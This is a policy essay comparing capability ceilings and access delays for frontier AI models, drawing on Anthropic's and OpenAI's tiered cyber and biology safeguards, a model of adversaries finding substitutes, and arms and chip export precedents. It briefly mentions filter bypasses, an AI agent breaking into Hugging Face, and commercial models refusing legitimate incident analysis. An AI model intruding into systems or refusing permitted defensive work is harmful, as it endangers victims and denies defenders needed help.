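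Suppose a new model is better than its predecessor at teaching, tax administration and breaking into computers. If the supplier delays access by six months, the recipient's schools and tax office have to wait because of the model's hacking ability, and the recipient's hackers still get the model when the delay ends. With a ceiling on hacking ability instead, the schools and tax office can use the new model from the first day, and the hackers may never get the part they want. Most work that a newer model improves isn't dangerous, so a narrow ceiling should harm the recipient less than a delay.

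### One model sold in two forms

Anthropic applied a capability ceiling when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, describing them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic released Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity classifiers, to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry classifiers but keep the cybersecurity ones.

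More than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to the older model, Opus 4.8. An office that drafts letters would hardly notice such a capability limit, but a biomedical institute would notice it constantly, because at launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. For those requests, the limit worked like a delay, since the institute would be using an older model.

Anthropic has since narrowed what it withholds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* specifies that the 85% refers to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. It also reports a partial loosening in cybersecurity, where Fable may now look for flaws in software but not write code that exploits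 them.

| Task | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary biology and medical questions | Often went to an older model | Fable usually answers | Available |
| Life-science research and development | Older model | Older model | Available to vetted life scientists |
| Finding software flaws | Older model | Fable answers, with some exceptions | Available to vetted security teams |
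| Writing code that exploits flaws | Older model | Older model | Fewer restrictions for vetted security teams |

Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark, gives a rough idea of how much the ceiling reduces performance. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so the safeguards lowered the score by about 5 points. The previous version, Fable 5, scored 42.0%, so a recipient one version behind would have lost another 14 points. Fable 5's blunter filters may account for some of that gap. Despite its safeguards, Fable 5.2 also did far better than Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index.

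By November 2026 the arrangement was fairly settled. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

### Checking the user as well as the request

OpenAI has shifted from restricting what its models do towards verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026). The company planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to the tools.

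OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. An ordinary customer who asks for a working attack on a published software flaw gets a refusal, or a safer tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. A verified defender gets the attack and a vulnerable program to test it on. A customer with GPT-5.5-Cyber can also have the model run the attack against a live system the customer is authorized to test. GPT-5.5-Cyber was at first hardly more capable than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less.

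By August OpenAI had divided its security programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model built working attacks for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small first group of customers to fears of misuse.

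Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a recipient with Fable already has the model it hopes to use more freely later. A specialised model such as GPT-6 Cyber is a separate product, so a guarantee worded as access to "the best general model" might never include it.

A third design would take these decisions away from developers. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers. "AI for Learning" has deliberately limited abilities, and anyone can use it, even anonymously. "AI for Exploration" is for researchers and businesses, and requires registration and identity checks that tighten as its abilities increase. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is for vetted organisations whose use the operator can log and cut off.

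Toh and Jain would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. Each rating gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

One dangerous ability is therefore enough to put a whole system in the top tier. A strict reading of this rule would put the model behind Fable in that tier, and a recipient's schools would lose a good tutor because the same model can hack. If Anthropic's filters work, they avoid this problem by sorting requests instead of systems.

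The top tier could also act as either a delay or a ceiling. Toh and Jain describe it as "at or near the frontier", which would make it a delay, because a model would leave the tier once enough newer ones had overtaken it. But they also want tests for dangerous abilities to be the main factor in setting the boundary between the second and third tiers. A model that fails those tests in 2026 will still fail them in 2030, so the tier would then act as a ceiling. An agreement that used these tiers would have to choose between the two definitions.

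### Whom does withholding delay?

Both rules assume that withholding a model will delay the people who would misuse it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines that assumption mathematically. When a developer restricts an AI model, a foreign intelligence service can try to steal it, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable model from another country. A small hospital has fewer of these options. Commey calls any model good enough for the same job a substitute, and asks who finds one sooner.

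The time each group needs is random and follows an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long the search has already lasted. If the rate is λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute by time t is:

1 − e^(−λt)

At Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 a year for defenders, the adversaries wait 12.6 months on average and the defenders wait 17.1 months.

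| Time since the developer restricted the model | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% |
| 12 months | 61% | 50% |
| 24 months | 85% | 75% |

To compare the two groups over the whole future, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have the ability, and gives later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ, the total is:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

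With ρ at 0.35 a year, this comes to 2.09 discounted years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders, an advantage of about two months for the adversaries. A always rises with λ, so withholding gives adversaries an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. This holds on average, but at these rates the defenders still find a substitute first 42% of the time.

The developer may still have reason to withhold the model, because many would-be attackers have no realistic substitute and release would give them an ability they lacked. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, release has added 3.7 times as much expected capability to the adversaries as to the defenders.

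### The defenders' head start

Commey also considers a compromise in which selected defenders get the model first and everyone else gets it after a window of τ years. The head start is useful only if the defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders finish at a rate μ, the chance of this is:

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

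Here λ_S is the adversaries' rate, 0.95. Commey sets μ at 2.5 a year, so defenders need about five months on average. The table also includes a slower group that needs a year and is probably more like a public hospital or a regional water company.

| Length of the window | Defenders who need 5 months on average | Defenders who need 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 20% |
| 6 months | 60% | 32% |
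| 12 months | 70% | 44% |
| No end | 72% | 51% |

For the faster group, extending the window from three months to six adds 18 percentage points, while making a one-year window permanent adds two. Past a certain point, only the adversaries' search matters. The slower group gains more from working faster than from a longer window. Doubling a six-month window raises this group's chance from 32% to 44%, but cutting its average deployment time to five months raises it to 60%. A supplier that wants to give defenders more time might therefore do more good by sending engineers than by adding months to the lag.

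These figures illustrate the reasoning and shouldn't set the terms of a treaty. Nobody has measured the rates, and Commey warns that the lag between model releases differs from the time an attacker needs to find a usable substitute. The model assumes that the groups search independently, which rules out a leak that arms everybody at once, and that the developer keeps to its announced timing.

Commey's policies concern the release of open weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are out. An access guarantee would usually keep the model on the supplier's machines, where the supplier can still monitor use and cut off abusers. Ending a delay is therefore less risky under a guarantee than in Commey's model, which is partly why the ranking of policies doesn't carry over to guarantees. At the baseline values, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years followed by release with safeguards, but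 Commey cautions against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% and the window in 31%.

Access in the model is also all or nothing, so it can't represent a ceiling directly. But the calculation can be applied to one ability at a time, which gives a reason to prefer ceilings. A supplier could share the abilities for which adversaries already have good substitutes and withhold the rest. Scores for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 suggest where that line might fall in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at detecting flaws but was well behind at building attacks from them. Anthropic drew a similar line with Fable 5.1, although its stated reason was that finding flaws helps defenders.

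### How ceilings fail

A filter that blocks attackers will also block some defenders. Commey describes a case from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team tried to use leading models through commercial APIs to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A state under a ceiling could face the same refusals during an attack on its power grid, so its response team would need vetted access in advance.

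Filters can also let through what they should block. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that preventing every bypass was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch. Concern about such bypasses led to the June 2026 suspension, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned with an additional filter. A delay avoids this weakness while it lasts because users can't access the model at all.

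A capability ceiling hardly works if the supplier hands over the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further, and can even weaken them by accident. The supplier therefore has to host the model to enforce a ceiling. Hosting gives the recipient newer AI but leaves the recipient dependent on a service that the supplier can turn off. A state that cares most about independence might prefer an older model whose weights it holds.

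A recipient's most serious objection to a ceiling is that it has no natural end. Let F(t) be the frontier's score in some restricted field, such as hacking. Under a delay of L, the recipient's gap is F(t) − F(t − L), which stays about the same if progress is steady. If a ceiling holds the recipient at a fixed level c, the gap is F(t) − c, which grows as long as the frontier improves. Buyers of weapons with reduced features face a similar problem.

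The pressure to tighten ceilings will probably grow too. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability is rated Critical under OpenAI's safety framework, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If ceilings follow such ratings, the supplier will have another reason to withhold more with each new model. The recipient's schools and tax office would keep up with the frontier while its security services fell steadily behind.

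### When the delay runs out

A delay set by time ends on the agreed date whether or not the supplier's customers have installed their fixes and governments have prepared. Claude Mythos Preview reached its first partners 143 days before Z.ai published the weights of the roughly comparable GLM-5.3. If defenders deployed their protection at Commey's rate of 2.5 a year, only 62% of them would have finished within those 143 days.

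Commey therefore recommends tying a head start to results, such as tested fixes and help for organisations that couldn't install them alone. A lag based on results is harder to predict than one based on the calendar. It could also last indefinitely if the supplier decides when the work is complete, which is the same fault a ceiling has.

Delay works much better against some dangers than others. Programmers can fix a software flaw in days and deliver the fix to millions of machines, so a few months' warning helps a lot. Vaccines and early-warning systems for new diseases take longer to build, so the same delay does little to protect against a model that could help someone design a pathogen. For abilities like that, a ceiling on capability makes more sense than a delay, together with access for people who work on defence. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*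 describes a similar arrangement, in which vetted developers and American government partners get access to the company's biology model.

### A short delay with a narrow ceiling

A supplier can withhold by both time and capability, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to security partners because it had no safeguards it trusted for general use. It used the delay to build filters, which made a longer delay unnecessary for most users. After 63 days it launched Fable 5 with broad limits on capability, which it then began to narrow.

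An access agreement could copy this sequence. The recipient's ordinary users would get the safeguarded model after a short delay for testing. The agreement would include a written list of the withheld abilities, with entries as specific as "writing code that exploits software flaws" rather than "cybersecurity". The recipient's vetted hospitals, laboratories and security teams would get fuller access on the same terms as their counterparts in the supplier's country.

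Current programmes don't offer foreigners that last part. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States, and Anthropic was coordinating with the American government on when to admit others. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European frustration that Washington decides which allies may use the models most capable of hacking. If even NATO members have to wait for permission, a recipient with a weaker claim should want its vetted users' rights written into the agreement.

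The parties would also have to agree on who can lift a ceiling. The developer knows the model best and can act fastest, as Anthropic's changes over a few months show, but it answers to its own government and shareholders. The supplier's government may keep a ceiling for strategic advantage while citing safety. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies each system from published tests, though they acknowledge that the science of testing is young. Such a body would need access to the unrestricted model, but a supplier may refuse to give foreigners that access.

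The burden of proof may matter as much as the choice of judge. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model's weights only when credible evidence shows that they can manage the risks. Applying that standard to a capability ceiling would keep an ability off limits until somebody proved it safe, which might never happen. An expiry date would reverse the burden, because each restriction could lapse after, say, six months unless the supplier showed the independent body that the danger remained.

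A ceiling could also lift automatically once an open-weight model has the same ability. The recipient could check this without inside information from the supplier, because anyone can test an open-weight model. By then the most capable adversaries could use the open model instead, so the restriction would mainly hold back the recipient's defenders. It might still keep the ability from some less capable attackers, since the best open models need a lot of hardware. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which is far beyond a lone criminal's budget. The ceiling should therefore lift once people of modest means can use the open model, which will usually be some months after its weights appear.

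## What do downgraded weapons exports show?

Governments withheld their best technology from foreign buyers long before AI. The Soviet Union exported tanks with weaker armour than those its own army used, and in the late 1990s the US Congress barred all exports of the F-22, an American stealth fighter. In the Middle East, the US government has more often sold the weapon but made the buyer wait for it, or left parts out. Congress reviews large arms sales, so there is a detailed public record of what the US withheld in these cases, for how long, and how the buyer responded.

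### Israel's qualitative military edge

The closest thing to a legal lag in the arms trade is probably the American commitment to Israel's "qualitative military edge". *Israel's Qualitative Military Edge and Possible U.S. Arms Sales* (Sharp, Zanotti and colleagues, 2020), a study for Congress, traces the idea to the Cold War, when American planners argued that their forces in Europe needed better weapons because the Warsaw Pact had greater numbers. The United States later applied the same reasoning to Israel, which is much smaller in land and population than its potential enemies. In 1981 the Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, told Congress that preserving this edge had been a central aim of American policy since the October 1973 war.

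For decades, the United States preserved Israel's military edge by practice rather than by law. Israel got the F-15 fighter in 1976, six years before Saudi Arabia, and the F-16 in 1980, three years before Egypt. When Israel and an Arab state flew the same American aircraft, Israel got a more advanced version or the right to customise its own. Congressional staff raised the issue of Israel's edge sale by sale, and some found the resulting assessments too subjective.

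Congress tried to make the process more objective in the Naval Vessel Transfer Act of 2008. The act defines Israel's edge as the ability to defeat any credible conventional threat, whether from one state, a possible coalition or a non-state group, with minimal damage and casualties. Israel must be able to do this with weapons that are technically superior to its opponents' and sufficient in number. The act requires the administration to assess the edge every four years. It also amended the Arms Export Control Act to require the administration to determine, before a major sale to any other Middle Eastern state, that the sale won't adversely affect Israel's edge.

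A 2014 law requires more frequent assessments, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Legal Requirement to Maintain Israel’s Qualitative Edge*. The administration must now also explain how Israel could cope with the buyer's new weapons, what extra equipment or training Israel might need, and what assurances Washington has given Israel.

A sale begins with a formal request from the buyer. The Defense Department evaluates the request, and American officials judge how the sale would affect Israel, often after long classified talks with the Israelis. The administration then informally tells the relevant committees about the sale, 20 to 40 days before it formally notifies Congress. The formal notice starts a review of 15 or 30 days, depending on the buyer. Congress can vote against the sale, but the president can veto that vote, and by 2020 Congress had never blocked a sale this way. However,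 its opposition has led administrations to change or withdraw several sales. Israel has no veto, as its defence minister, Benny Gantz, acknowledged in 2020.

The law protects Israel's lead over its neighbours, which is a different aim from protecting America's own. The United States could stay ahead by selling everyone in the region the same older aircraft, but Israel would then have no edge. An AI supplier that made a similar promise to an ally would limit what it could offer others. If the ally's access is two months behind the frontier and the supplier has promised it a six-month lead over other recipients, they must all be at least eight months behind. A state that won't accept more than six months then can't get a deal unless the supplier breaks its promise to the ally or gives up some of its own lead.

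Washington's usual solution has been to give Israel something better each time it sells to a neighbour:

| Year | Sale to a neighbour | What Israel got or was offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | F-15s to Saudi Arabia | Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, and American equipment stored in Israel |
| 2007 | Guided bombs to Saudi Arabia | A more advanced version of the bombs |
| 2013 | Advanced F-16s to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Refuelling aircraft, missiles, radar and V-22 aircraft |

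The United States had never before offered the V-22, which takes off like a helicopter, to another country. Israel later cancelled the purchase to save money. This kind of compensation preserves Israel's lead over its neighbours by improving both sides' weapons, so every sale to a neighbour also tends to bring Israel closer to the American frontier. A supplier that wants to keep a minimum lead for itself should be careful about also promising one to an ally.

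The edge also applies to Israel's forces as a whole and doesn't guarantee that each of its weapons is better. An Israeli minister acknowledged in 2020 that the UAE's F-16s were more advanced than Israel's.

### The F-16/79

President Jimmy Carter's May 1977 policy to restrain arms sales barred companies from developing advanced weapons only for export. But friendly governments kept asking for the newest fighters, and in January 1980 Carter made an exception for an "intermediate" export fighter, better than the older F-5E but worse than the F-16. Manufacturers had to pay for its development themselves, and the plane had to be hard for buyers to upgrade without American approval.

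General Dynamics, which made the F-16, created the F-16/79 by replacing the fighter's engine with the J79, an older, heavier and less powerful engine that Washington had already approved for export. The F-16/79 first flew on 29 October 1980 and cost only about $20 million to develop, according to Blose in *US Arms Transfer Policy and the F-X*. The performance figures come from *The Export Fighter Program*, a 1986 study by Kelly, a US Air Force colonel.

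| | F-16/79 | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine thrust | 19,000 lb | 24,000 lb |
| Empty weight | 17,000 lb | 15,500 lb |
| Thrust-to-weight ratio | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Maximum external load | 15,200 lb | 20,450 lb |
| Combat radius | About 400 nautical miles | 500 nautical miles |
| Air-to-air missiles | 4 | 4 |

The export version of the F-16 had about a fifth less thrust and range than the ordinary one, and could carry about a quarter less. It could still capably defend a country's own airspace, which was what Carter's policy intended. Nobody hid the difference from buyers. A standard reference book published the figures, and Venezuela flight-tested the aircraft before asking for the ordinary F-16.

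Washington approved 42 countries as possible customers for the export fighters, but by May 1986 none had placed a firm order. The policy behind the aircraft lasted eighteen months, until President Ronald Reagan replaced it with a more permissive one in July 1981. That autumn the United States sold Pakistan 40 ordinary F-16s. Kelly argues that other governments then wanted the F-16 to show that they were equally valued allies. They also distrusted a fighter that America's own forces didn't fly. The trade magazine Australian Aviation questioned why anyone would settle for a "detuned" F-16 when so many countries had been able to buy the full version.

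The weaker engine can't be the whole explanation, because a rival export fighter that didn't have one did no better. Northrop spent around $1 billion on the F-5G (later renamed the F-20), a thorough redesign of its F-5. Jordan turned the plane down in April 1982 because it wanted the F-16. A Jordanian official said his country had to look for "quality rather than quantity".

Buyers had accepted a lesser fighter before. Northrop and its foreign partners built about 2,300 of the earlier F-5s, which were cheap to maintain. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the F-5 succeeded because the United States largely gave it away to counter Soviet influence. A state may therefore accept second-best technology if it is nearly free or if nothing better is for sale, but is much less likely to do so after the supplier has sold the best version to a neighbour. An AI supplier that put neighbouring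 states under different lags could expect the one with the longer lag to object for the same reason.

### Saudi Arabia's F-15s

The United States sold Saudi Arabia real F-15s but withheld some of their equipment. The Carter administration proposed the sale of 60 jets in 1978. To get it through Congress, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, promised in May that the Saudi jets would not have conformal fuel tanks, which fit closely against the body of the aircraft and extend its range, or racks for carrying more bombs. He added that the United States did not intend to sell anything else that would improve the jets' range or ability to attack ground targets. The Saudis also agreed not to base them at Tabuk, the airfield nearest Israel.

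Saudi Arabia therefore knew exactly what the jets lacked. In July its defence minister, Prince Sultan, asked for a commitment to upgrade them so that they could carry more bombs. American officials refused.

Within three years Washington had reversed its position. The Iranian revolution, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Iran–Iraq War had made Saudi security seem more urgent. In October 1981, about three and a half years after Brown's promise about conformal fuel tanks, the Reagan administration formally proposed selling the kingdom more than 100 of them, together with AWACS radar aircraft. The Senate allowed the sale by 52 votes to 48. By the dates that Sharp and colleagues give, Saudi Arabia didn't acquire the F-15 until 1982, so Washington had agreed to sell the tanks before the kingdom had the aircraft to put them on.

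A limit on the number of aircraft lasted longer. In 1987 Saudi Arabia wanted 12 more F-15s to replace losses. The Reagan administration agreed that any aircraft above the original 60 would stay in the United States, at Saudi expense, until the kingdom needed them. The next year Congress wrote the cap into law and barred the sale of the F-15E, a version built for ground attack. It let the president waive both limits in the national interest. In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush used the waiver, and he sold Saudi Arabia 24 more F-15s that month. No member of Congress appears to have objected publicly.

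Both governments could easily check compliance with the cap of 60, which is presumably why they took such trouble to stay under it. But the limit didn't hold once the supplier needed the buyer to be stronger. A maximum or minimum lag in an AI agreement could be just as precise and still be abandoned in a crisis, particularly if the supplier can waive it alone.

Later sales eroded the original restrictions further. In 2010 the United States offered Saudi Arabia 84 new advanced multirole F-15s with modern radar, and an upgrade of 70 older jets to the same standard. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the announcement came less than two weeks after Israel signed for 20 F-35s, the newer stealth fighter. Saudi Arabia's aircraft had improved far beyond the limits Brown had promised Congress, and Israel's edge now came from the F-35.

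### The F-35 in the Middle East

Israel received its first F-35 in 2016. Even Israel can't alter the aircraft's software code, which the American government and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, keep to themselves. But Israel can add its own electronics and weapons, with the Americans doing the programming. It can also operate its jets without the computer network that manages maintenance and spare parts for other users.

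The UAE had wanted the F-35 since 2014 and saw its chance in 2020, when it normalised relations with Israel. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, opposed a sale. In October he and his defence minister, Benny Gantz, dropped their opposition, saying that the United States was upgrading Israel's forces. On 10 November the State Department notified Congress of a $23.4 billion package that included 50 F-35s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Sale of the F-35 to the UAE Supports U.S. National Security* (2020).

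Experts suggested several ways to keep the Emirati jets behind Israel's. The United States could fit weaker sensors and weapons, refuse to sell the external fuel tanks the jets would need to reach Israel, or sell fewer aircraft. It could also rely on the UAE's dependence on American maintenance. Sharp and colleagues thought the UAE would probably demand the same technology as Israel.

The wait for delivery would have produced a large gap even without a downgrade. The American ambassador to Israel expected delivery to take another six or seven years. In September 2026, nearly six years after the notice to Congress, Israel was still the only state in the region flying the F-35.

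Proposing a sale to one state also encouraged others to ask. Qatar formally requested the F-35 within weeks of the UAE, and some observers saw this as an attempt to keep up with its neighbour.

On 17 September 2026, the State Department approved a possible sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia for $24.3 billion. Israeli officials had wanted Washington to make the sale conditional on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel, according to Ynetnews' *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026), but the administration went ahead without that condition. American intelligence agencies had also warned that China might obtain the aircraft's technology through espionage or its military ties with the kingdom. *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* (Morganbesser, 2026) reported the next day that Congress still had to review the sale and would probably face pressure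 to oppose it. If delivery took the six or seven years once expected for the UAE, the first Saudi jets would arrive in 2032 or 2033, at least sixteen years after Israel's.

The dispute over this sale shows how little the legal standard settles. The State Department says in its notice that the sale "will not alter the military balance in the region". *Israel concerned Saudi F-35 sale could undermine IDF’s military edge* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that Israel's defence establishment opposes it on military grounds. Both could be sincere, because the law doesn't specify how many casualties are "minimal" or which coalition of enemies is credible. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because the determination can be classified and the notices to Congress use much the same sentence from one sale to the next.

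An AI agreement that promised access "comparable to the frontier" would invite the same argument. A maximum gap in benchmark points has its own weaknesses, but both sides could calculate whether the supplier had exceeded it.

### Buying from someone else

A buyer that dislikes the terms can threaten to buy elsewhere. In 1975 the Ford administration wanted to sell Jordan 14 batteries of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, and congressional opponents reportedly offered to approve six. King Hussein insisted on all 14 and threatened to get an air defence system from another supplier. Jordan got all 14, but had to install the missiles in fixed positions south and east of Amman, farther from Israel. It first rejected those conditions as "affecting its national dignity" but later accepted them. Jonathan Bingham, a congressman who had sponsored a resolution against the sale, gave up partly because he believed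 Jordan would otherwise buy from someone else.

The threat got Jordan more missiles but not the freedom to move them. American officials made a similar argument for the 1978 F-15 sale to Saudi Arabia, telling Congress that the Saudis would otherwise buy French fighters without restrictions. More recently, Egypt sought the Russian Su-35 despite the risk of American sanctions. A former Egyptian defence official asked why Washington objected to that purchase when it wouldn't sell Egypt the F-35 it had sold Israel.

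Changing suppliers is slow and expensive for an air force, which has to retrain pilots and mechanics and replace its stock of parts. That may be one reason the United States still provided nearly 45% of the arms imported by Middle Eastern states between 2000 and 2019, compared with 19% from Russia and about 2.5% from China. Switching AI models is much easier, especially if the new model is open-weight, so a recipient's threat to switch should be more credible than Jordan's was, at least until its alternative falls far behind.

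### Where the comparison with AI fails

The length of a weapons lag is almost useless as a guide to AI. Egypt got the F-16 three years after Israel and was still flying it decades later. With a three-year lag in AI, the time horizon would double ten times at the pace METR reported in November 2026, so the frontier model could handle tasks about a thousand times as long as the recipient's model could. Even at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, the tasks would be about 35 times as long.

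Suppliers also have much less control over an aircraft after delivery. Iran ordered 160 F-16s and seven AWACS aircraft in the 1970s, and the new government didn't get them only because the 1979 revolution came before they were delivered. Once a buyer has the aircraft, a supplier can still stop sending parts and technicians. An American official told Congress in 1986 that this would bring Saudi Arabia's AWACS programme "rapidly to a halt", but the kingdom would have kept the aircraft. The F-35 gives the supplier more control, because most users depend on the American-run maintenance network and couldn't keep flying the aircraft for long without it.

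A supplier that hosts an AI model has even more control than an arms exporter because it can withdraw or weaken the model overnight. It therefore has less need for a long lag to protect itself if the recipient turns hostile. The recipient is at greater risk, because an air force that loses its supplier has some months to adapt, while a ministry using a hosted model may have none. A supplier that hands over the model's weights gives up this control, much as if it had delivered an aircraft that never needs spare parts.

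Finally, aircraft are easier to inspect than AI models. Anyone can see that a fuel tank is missing, and Venezuela could measure the F-16/79's performance in flight and compare it with published figures for the F-16. A state that receives an AI model can test only for the abilities it thinks to test, and a poor score may come from a hidden limit on reasoning or from a badly chosen test. Modern aircraft have some of the same problem, since even Israel can't alter the F-35's code, but Israel can at least fly its jets against other aircraft. If an agreement measures the lag from a model that the supplier has never released, the recipient has nothing to compare its own model with.

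## What do generation limits on chips, satellite signals and imagery show?

Israel's military edge has never been given a number, but governments did set one for the gap they wanted to keep in each of chipmaking, satellite navigation and satellite photography. Someone then had to decide when to change each number.

### Two generations behind

Around 2000, American officials tried to keep China's chip industry at least two generations behind the commercial state of the art, which they took to mean three to four years. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes this policy in *Export Controls* (2002). A generation was a fairly clear unit because chipmakers measured progress by feature size, the width of the smallest parts on a chip, and counted each standard reduction, such as from 0.35 to 0.25 microns, as a new generation.

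The limit itself was much less clear, because nobody had written it down. Export regulations did not mention generations. A senior Commerce Department official described the practice to GAO in March 2001, but three departments later denied in comments that it was policy. In the same comments, the Commerce Department confirmed that it limited certain exports to two generations behind.

The practice failed on its own terms:

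| Year | Smallest features made in China (microns) | Smallest features made in the US (microns) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 8.6 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

By 2002 China was one generation behind or less. It had advanced by buying from abroad, and all eight of its newest major plants had foreign partners or owners. The United States belonged to the 33-country Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, but it was the only member worried about selling chipmaking equipment to China, and no member could veto another's sales. When Washington refused to let the New Jersey company Emcore sell a machine to a Chinese institute in 1998, the institute bought a similar one from Germany. In 2001 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought from Sweden instead of another American company because the American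 licence was taking too long. The Commerce Department later approved a more advanced American machine for SMIC.

The US government also put little effort into its controls. Between 1997 and 2000, it refused about 0.5% by value of nearly $1.6 billion in licence applications for equipment and materials. Its officials in China had not inspected any of the licensed chipmaking equipment in five years, and the Commerce Department had not studied what foreign suppliers could offer since 1987. The published control list still used a threshold of 0.50 microns, four generations behind the best chips of 2002.

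The gap then stopped closing for a while, and a 2008 GAO follow-up found China still one generation behind. So China caught up most of the way, but the last generation was harder to buy than the others.

The chosen unit may also have mattered little for the stated military purpose. The F-22 fighter, then in testing, used a processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations older than what Chinese plants could make. GAO's experts thought China's defence industry was held back more by trouble making complex systems work together.

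For finished computers, the US government used a published threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Another report with the same title, GAO's *Export Controls*, explains that the president raised the threshold from time to time as technology advanced. Publishing a threshold made the rule easier to follow but didn't settle how high it should be. Members of Congress were already questioning the rationale for relaxing it, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

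### "As large of a lead as possible"

The Biden administration gave up on a fixed lead in September 2022. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called the old approach a "sliding scale" under which America needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He argued that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" because advanced logic and memory chips underpin so much else.

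Customs officers need a specific number to enforce a goal like that. The following month, the Commerce Department set fixed performance limits on the AI chips that companies could sell to China. American chips kept improving while the limits stayed the same, so the permitted gap widened without further rule changes, as Sullivan wanted.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed products to fit under the limits, starting with the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections between chips. The Commerce Department rewrote the limits a year later to close that gap, and Nvidia responded with the H20. The main limit by then was on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's processing power multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 had a TPP of about 2,400, compared with 15,832 for the H100, a leading chip of the time. But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory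 than the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal when a chip is running a finished model rather than training one. The difference between the two chips was therefore much smaller for some of the work that customers wanted to do.

American officials then disagreed about whether the H20 was too good to sell to China. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China objected that the H20 was far better than anything Chinese firms could mass-produce, especially in memory (*Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). The committee also believed that H20s had helped DeepSeek build its R1 model.

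### The H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it Nvidia's "second-best AI chip". Whether a chip is "second-best" depends on how the company arranges its product range, and so does whether a promised AI model is "one generation behind".

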